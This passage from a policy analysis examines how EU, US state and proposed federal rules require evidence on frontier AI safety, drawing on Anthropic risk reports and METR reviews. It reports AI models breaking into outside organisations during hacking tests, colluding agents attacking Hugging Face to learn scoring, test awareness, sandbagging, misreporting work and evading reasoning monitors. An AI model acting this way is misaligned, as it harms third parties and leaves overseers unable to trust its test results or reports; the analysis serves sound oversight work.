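or one in 100,000. If all five models relied on a single evaluation of the first, the chance would be one in ten. Evaluators tend to use similar methods and overlook similar things, so the real difference would be smaller, but repeated testing would still help.

The Code limits the problem somewhat, because a model that qualified by comparison counts as having skipped parts of the full assessment and so probably cannot become the next reference model. If it could, ten successive increases of 2 per cent could add up to 22 per cent without any outside test. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the status was lost because someone found a new way around the filters, though the developer must keep the risk acceptable in the meantime. A short outside test of the safeguards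 on each new model would remove much of the danger and cost far less than a full evaluation.

### Objections to outside testing and the access that evaluators need

The Code's first draft, published in November 2024, already proposed external testing. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, complained during the drafting that outside risk assessments would be burdensome. Companies could also argue that the Code demands more than the law, since the Act's preamble accepts internal testing where appropriate. There are also practical objections, since giving outsiders access can expose trade secrets or the model itself, qualified evaluators are scarce, and several weeks of testing can delay a release while competitors go ahead.

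Supporters of outside testing worry about what developers do under the same competitive pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, warned in October 2026 that companies might release products they had not tested enough, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A developer's own testers may be excellent, but the developer loses money if they find a reason to delay a release.

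The Code already addresses some of the practical objections. It requires evaluators to have security procedures and agree to protect confidential information, and the search exception allows for a shortage of evaluators. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses technical safeguards that could protect evaluators and developers' data during remote testing. The objection based on the Act's wording is stronger, but it is mainly a reason not to sign the Code. Four weeks of outside testing seems a modest burden for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

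The value of the testing depends on the evaluators' access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The paper also notes that the Code calls for appropriate access without specifying what this means in practice. Appendix 3.4 lists several deeper kinds of access but qualifies the list with "as appropriate", which leaves the requirement open to interpretation.

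Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to prompts, as a customer sees them | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the model's reasoning or the probabilities behind its answers | Whether the model is hiding an ability or has noticed the test |
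| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal calculations | Whether someone who stole the model could retrain it to stop refusing |

Developers can also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training, at any of these levels. It lets evaluators measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. The imaginary developer has to show how much time its safeguards add to an attack by someone with only an ordinary account, and an evaluator can measure that with black-box access. But an evaluator with four weeks may miss a weakness that attackers will find in a year, and deeper access can help the evaluator find it sooner. If the developer also claims that its model would be of little use to a thief, black-box testing is not enough. Tlaie and Farrell favour deeper access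 than black-box testing in general, because some risks may be visible only inside the model.

### What the AI Office can do about a gap

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

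If the imaginary developer's report contained no independent test, officials would probably begin by requesting information under Article 91. They could ask for the test, the record of the search for an evaluator or the comparison with a reference model. If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

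The detailed rules for these evaluations came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They could give officials much better access than most outside evaluators get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the developer cannot see what officials are testing. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they have worked under contract for any developer in the past 12 months. That could make experts harder to find, since many experienced evaluators have worked with the leading companies.

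These powers let officials run tests themselves, so a developer that fears a bad result gains less by skipping a test. Officials would need skilled staff and secure equipment, however, and the Commission is still building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there appears to be both an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A missing evaluation could establish the infringement, but officials would still need evidence of the danger, which the evaluation might have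 supplied.

The AI Office's main public step so far has been to send requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. In the first set, officials asked what access outside evaluators had received and what the company had done about their recommendations, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy.

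Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). By including guidance, the Commission gave companies fairer notice than the FDA gave e-cigarette makers in 2021.

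The Commission took a harsher tone on 11 September, after AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a developer or restricted a general-purpose model under the Act by mid-October, so it is still unclear whether it will treat a missing outside evaluation as a serious breach.

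### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, according to guidance from the European Commission. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, concludes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the rules, so an incident in a controlled test may not be covered either. This is a practical problem because OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests.

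The Code's coverage of unreleased models is not entirely clear. Once a model is on the market, the Code's definition of "model" includes its other versions, even those with few or no safeguards, so the Code may cover unreleased versions too. Signatories also promise to manage risks during development, and their reports must outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office may therefore learn something about a successor before it reaches the market.

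The clearest gap is that a company might use a wholly new model only for its own research, for years and without any outside evaluation, and not breach Article 55. Keeping the model off the market prevents customers from misusing it and removes most of the danger in the hypothetical biological-weapons case. But someone could still steal the model, or it could attack another company's computers during a test.

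## Safety cases written by frontier AI developers

Outsiders learn about a company's unreleased models mostly from documents the company chooses to publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the most complete of these documents, its risk reports. They cover all its models, released or not, and contain most parts of a safety case: claims, evidence and a rating of the remaining risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several sections of the reports. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue.

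### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. Its most explicit argument concerns misalignment. Anthropic calls a model misaligned when something in its internal processing could affect its output and would strike a reasonable, fully informed person as unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. This excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

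The argument divides misalignment into three kinds: what Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it would appear in many situations), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total risk is then

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that kind $i$ exists, $h_i$ the harm to expect if it does, and $u_i$ the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in the terms mostly with words such as "very unlikely". It makes eight claims:

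1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving signs that monitors would notice.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
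6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight routes are a sufficient account of the threats.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose is low.

The evidence includes tests of whether models can reason without writing their reasoning down, audits of their behaviour, experience with earlier models and monitoring of how staff use them. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts several of the claims but finds the fourth weakly supported because the evidence is mostly the company's own experience. He rejects the seventh claim because preparing for eight listed dangers shows little about a company's readiness for one that isn't listed.

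Anthropic admits four main gaps. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it can detect, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic's claims taken together implied a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because of this uncertainty. This is a mild version of counting gaps as added uncertainty, but the company itself decides how much they change the rating.

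The company also sets the standard of acceptability. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under its current policy, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company able to do several potentially beneficial things. A regulator could hardly adopt that test, since any leading developer can count its own position as a benefit.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have rejected the August report. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but the trust had not requested a review when the report came out.

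### What METR concluded

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on automated research and rejected its safety case but accepted the conclusion. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

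METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

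A regulator that required a sound staff survey would have returned this safety case for revision, while one that weighed all the evidence could have approved it. METR gives separate verdicts on the case and the risk, so it can tell the developer that the argument is poor without delaying a model that seems safe. But some of the evidence that made up for the weak argument in METR's rating came from the months after release, and a regulator deciding before release would not have had it.

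METR also complained that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research and missed the possibility that models would greatly speed it up first. By November this was the main issue. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's new estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

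| METR's review | What METR had to work with | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research (February report) | The report and some non-public material | Evidence inadequate, but risk very low |
| October 2026, on misalignment (August report) | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Questions about method, but risk low |
| November 2026, on automated research (August report) | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

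The October conclusion is taken from Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much deeper access, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and thought a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. The disagreement matters because Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports and also decides whether a model has reached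 it.

Access improved during the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In November, however, redactions kept some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk secret, so readers have to trust METR on those findings, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

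### Why a good test result may mean little

A rule that requires evidence from a named test works only if the test measures what the regulator cares about. A test of a frontier model can fail to do so if the model recognises the test, cheats on it, or has abilities that the tester does not draw out.

Anthropic measures whether its models recognise that they are being tested by examining transcripts of its automated behavioural audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32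 per cent for Opus 5. These percentages describe audits rather than ordinary use, and the scores depend on how well the tools read the model's internal states.

Suppose auditors run 1,000 scenarios and see no sabotage. If every scenario is informative, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the 430 in which the model reacted to the test tell them nothing, the limits become

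$$\frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{570} \approx 0.53\%$$

That loss would be tolerable if the 430 scenarios were a random sample, but they probably aren't. A scenario that gives a model an easy chance to cause serious harm looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does, so the auditors may be left with the 570 scenarios that matter least.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic publishes how often test awareness matters but hardly anything about its effect, not even whether it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, notes that Anthropic also takes seriously the possibility of deliberate underperformance, in which a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills because a person told it to or because it chose to.

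Cheating, by contrast, inflates results. If a model finds out how its work will be graded, it can earn a high score without the skill that the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes a milder problem. This model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, so a grader who relies on the model's own account will give it too much credit.

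How capable a model looks can also depend on the choice of test. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Under a rule that specified the first test, Model 2 would have looked like a minor update. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can also change with the order of the answer options, or with whether the questions are multiple-choice. A regulator that requires a particular test can therefore still have to ask how the developer ran it.

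### One failure, several safeguards

Weighing evidence holistically avoids dependence on one test, but it can give a developer credit for several safeguards that would all fail together. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into the systems of real outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

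The isolated environment, the model's own reluctance to attack real victims, and staff who could read the logs were all meant to provide protection. The configuration error broke the isolation. It also weakened the model's reluctance, because the model had been given a reason to think that the victims were imaginary. Staff access to the logs did little good at the time, since people who believe a test is isolated have less reason to look for attacks on outsiders. The filters that stop ordinary customers from using Claude for hacking were off, as is standard in these tests. The same outside partner built the tests in which all four incidents happened, so the number of separate tests gave less protection than it seemed to.

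Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a fourth because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which it found only in August while assembling material for METR. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system. Anthropic did not know this when it rated the model's sabotage risk as very low in February. METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on the same model in March, in unredacted form, also before anyone had found the incident. The incident suggests that reviewers need the raw records as well as the argument. It does not prove that the rating was wrong, since a break-in by a confused model in a badly built test is much less serious than a catastrophe.

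Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, but using Claude to search for its own misconduct makes the result depend on the model's honesty and skill, which the search is partly supposed to check.

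According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reading of Anthropic's report, the company disclosed a gap in its biological and chemical safeguard filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it downgraded its earlier assessment as a result. The February report had listed red-team tests of those filters, payments to outsiders who broke them, and a search for publicly known ways around them. A rule requiring a red-team test would therefore not have caught the gap, though routine checks that the filters were working everywhere they should have been might have.

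The misalignment argument has the same structural weakness. Anthropic concedes that if its first claim is false and the models can act covertly, many of the other claims fail as well. Audits and monitoring both assume that a misaligned model would leave visible signs. A large part of the case therefore rests on the first claim, and the eight claims and several layers of safeguards provide less independent support than a reader might assume.

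### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

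Beforehand, OpenAI did not have good evidence that the test environment would keep agents this capable from escaping. It also did not know what hundreds of agents would do together, and could not have learned this by testing single agents. Finally, it had no proof that its staff would notice an escape within hours, and they took a week to notice this one.

The usual evidence requirements would have covered none of these. They require tests of a model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI was running one when the attack happened. Requiring more of these tests without also regulating the test environment could have made an incident like this more likely. Outside assessment alone might not have helped either, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already examined the danger of rogue agents inside four companies, including OpenAI.

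A narrower rule would have been more useful. It could have required developers to show, before running a hacking test with safeguards switched off, that independent testers had tried and failed to escape the test environment, that staff had checked its internet connections, and that someone would read the logs within a day. The evidence for such a rule existed before July, although the rule is easy to write in hindsight, as is one requiring the fuel-leak records missing from the Nimrod safety case. Three of Anthropic's four intrusions happened in the spring and one in January, and a duty to check and report test logs could have revealed them in time to warn OpenAI.

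Mowshowitz also points out that the agents in the attack did much of the harm incidentally while pursuing something else. Anthropic's eight routes concentrate on deliberate sabotage and escape, so a safety case could have argued convincingly against all eight without discussing this kind of harm.

### Gates that companies set for themselves

On 7 August, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after internal tests showed large gains in hacking and independent programming work, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026*. On 18 August, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026*.

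OpenAI also requires a new model to pass an alignment test before more of its staff may use it, an evidence requirement the company set for itself. In September it shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal.

A mandatory test can be useful even if models recognise it. If they behave better when they think someone is watching, a pass is weak evidence of safety, but a failure is strong evidence of a problem. Such a test can support a decision like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, so a failure is not always strong evidence. The Claude models that broke into real organisations had instructions describing the whole task as a simulation, and might have held back if they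 had known it was real.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, shows that passing an alignment test can be weak evidence of safety. OpenAI reported that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at getting past the monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more test-aware model mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone can't prove this, but they are weaker evidence of alignment than the same scores were for the older model.

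OpenAI's September proposal would add an earlier review, during training. A safety case for a training run needs different claims from a case for release. No customer is using the model yet, so refusal training and user vetting hardly matter. The developer has to show that the model cannot act outside the training environment and that staff would notice and stop it if it did. The evidence would come from attempts to break the environment, records of earlier runs and tests of the monitoring. The weaknesses that OpenAI admits in GPT-6.2 Astra are directly relevant to the claim about monitoring. Unless a law gave the power to someone else, OpenAI's leaders would accept or reject the case, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

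The proposal would still fill a gap in the coverage of unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and EU law. Under the framework, the assessment of systemic risks covers models that the company has released, but it covers models used internally only in some cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time.

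Anthropic also sets conditions for release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it released them to a limited set of partners. However, a company can remove conditions it set for itself, and the current version of Anthropic's policy no longer includes its earlier promise to stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk.

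Outside testing can be voluntary too. Companies choose whether to submit models to AISI, the British testing body, so Anthropic would have broken no British rule if, as reported, it did not submit Mythos 5.1 before release. That report is unconfirmed and should not carry much weight. AISI may also have had little capacity for the riskiest tests, which it had paused for a time to tighten its own security.

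Companies' internal approval checks also depend on staff who can refuse approval. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn and said that the leading companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his view that the remedy has to go beyond specific rules or new laws and change the companies' culture. This is a fair warning about any checklist, but regulators can request logs more easily than they can inspect a company's culture.

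### Fixed standards or open arguments

These failures contribute to a dispute over whether regulators should turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that they do so, because once reviewers agree which argument works, every developer can follow it without further debate. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is a living document, which engineers revise from the first design until they retire the system, and that fixed rules would remove the flexibility that is the reason for using one.

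The objection is right about complete arguments, since a standard written in 2024 that relied on refusal rates or on a model's written reasoning would already need replacing. It is less convincing about parts of an argument. For decades, British offshore law has combined safety cases with a few fixed rules, such as the one on shutdown valves. A fixed rule could likewise cover whether a test environment has an internet connection, because the answer is clear and a model cannot change it by behaving well during an audit. Alignment meets neither condition, so a pass mark for it would soon become misleading.

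Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A reader needs to know why passing those tests would rule out the danger. Fixed standards could encourage this omission, because a developer with the required result feels no need to explain it.

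The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm the reasoning of the people who write them. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticising bad ones. The Anthropic reports contain evidence for both views. Counting a missing survey answer as a "no" is a small error, but it favoured the author's conclusion. But writing the August report also led Anthropic to publish embarrassing facts it did not have to disclose, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind about their value.

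Greenblatt's worry would carry less weight if other people could check the evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. A developer may announce that an external red team found no help with weapons above some threshold, but it will almost never publish the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list each safety claim and the material needed to check it. The material would fall into one of three tiers:

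- authors publish enough for anyone to repeat the test, and may make the claim at full strength;
- authors show dangerous or confidential material to approved reviewers, and may make a strong but qualified claim;
- authors show the material to nobody, and may mention the claim as background but not use it to justify a release.

The proposal works like a presumptive requirement attached to the claim rather than the product. A developer may withhold the evidence, but then has to claim less. METR's new arrangement with Anthropic would roughly fit the second tier. A regulator could use the same scale to decide how much weight to give each claim in a safety case. The proposal covers only conference papers, so a company can still publish its safety claims on its own website instead.

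Repeating a test also catches only some kinds of error. Outsiders who reran Anthropic's staff survey or recounted its answers could have found the faults that METR found. But if Mythos 5.2 behaves well because it detects an audit, every reviewer who repeats the audit may get the same reassuring result.

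## Laws and proposals for approving frontier models

No American state requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from these models, but the laws rely mainly on publication and fines, and only Illinois adds an outside audit. Several proposals from 2026 go further. Anthropic wants a government agency with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body to test frontier models and eventually to decide which ones companies may release in the United States. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei compares the oversight he wants for AI with the rules for aircraft and medicines. Critics had already questioned whether drug-style approval suits AI.

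### What three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

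All three laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

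| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Duty to publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same |
| Duty to be audited | None | None | Every year |
| Duty to obtain approval | None | None | None |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
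| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose the imaginary developer, which has no independent red-team test of its AI assistant, releases it in California. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires the developer's report to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, and the report may lawfully say that they were not involved at all. Skipping the test would break the law only if the company's own framework had promised one, because a large developer must follow its framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little. The company can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not let an official stop the release in any of these situations.

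The fines are also small. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours, while it could be fined €15 million under the EU's AI Act. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent, but only if someone reads the reports.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

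Under the amended text from the New York State Assembly (2026), a large developer still may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This statement is the only document a company needs to operate lawfully, and it lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but contains no safety evidence. The specific penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a nearly identical provision. New York's version could expand, because the state office that runs the scheme may consider further reporting requirements.

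The Illinois audit is the only outside check that any of the three laws requires. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and whether its internal controls work. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act gives auditors the unredacted documents, but a developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

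The auditor does not have to test the model, and a company that fully follows a weak framework can get a clean report. In the imaginary case, the auditor would object to the missing red-team test only if the company had promised that test in its framework. A compliance audit is better suited to finding safeguards that a company has promised but not switched on. A careful auditor might find a fault like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biological and chemical filters.

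The state laws cover developers' internal use of models, which the EU rules largely leave out. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months. The summaries are not public and officials don't receive the full assessments, but they may still learn about a dangerous model that never goes on sale.

### Who would judge a model under the 2026 proposals

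Testing is voluntary at the federal level. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, neither of which requires companies to do anything. The evaluations follow an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. IAPP's *A View From DC* calls the order a pivot toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

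That same month, the government stopped two Anthropic models without any set procedure for reviewing evidence. After Amazon researchers got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick put that model and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, but it had no published standard to meet and no set way to contest the finding.

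Legislators and companies have since proposed more orderly arrangements. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, and Hassabis followed with a proposal in July. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for national rules in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Australian government announced its plan on 10 November, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

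| Proposal | Evidence that must exist | Who judges it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety framework, incident reports, outside verification | A verification organisation with a federal licence | Liability of up to $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's framework | Tests in four risk areas, a risk report every six months, an outside review | An independent evaluator, then a government agency | Fines, and possibly a ban on further releases |
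| Hassabis's plan | The standards body's own tests for hacking, biological and deception risks | The standards body | Nothing at first; later, no release in the US |
| OpenAI's national rules | Common tests and an independent assessment | Assessors who cannot block a release | Penalty still to be settled |
| Australia's plan | Safety framework, risk management, outside evaluation, incident notices | A new regulator, helped by the Australian AI Safety Institute | "Significant penalties", not yet defined |

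Anthropic's framework comes closest to a required-evidence rule. The agency could act on any of four findings, of which only the last is about danger: a required report or evaluation is missing; the evaluator was not independent or qualified; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Under one option in the framework, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could then block the company's next release over a missing evaluation, but a model that its own experts considered dangerous could stay on sale if the developer and the evaluator both called it safe.

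Anthropic offers this option as protection against an overbearing agency, and the export-control episode makes the worry easy to understand. But it leaves a great deal to the evaluator. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A company that could ask all five and publish the most favourable review would get a pass with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

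if their errors were independent. With one evaluator assigned at random, the probability is 0.2. Anthropic recognises the problem and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

The framework is also less like drug approval than Amodei's comparison suggests, because a new model can go on sale before any outsider has reviewed it. An evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, and the agency can then forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

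Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft federal bill. Citing Politico, The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. Automated AI research, the framework's fourth risk area, is not among the reported grounds. Like the AI Office in Brussels, officials would struggle to show an urgent danger without the missing evaluation.

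Under Hassabis's plan, one body would both test models and judge the results. Developers would share models up to 30 days before release, about as long as the 20 working days that the EU's Code considers suitable for most evaluations. Once the assessment had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Because the body would run the tests, a company could not quietly skip one. However, the body would need to set a pass mark for deception, and a model that recognised the test could change its behaviour to meet it.

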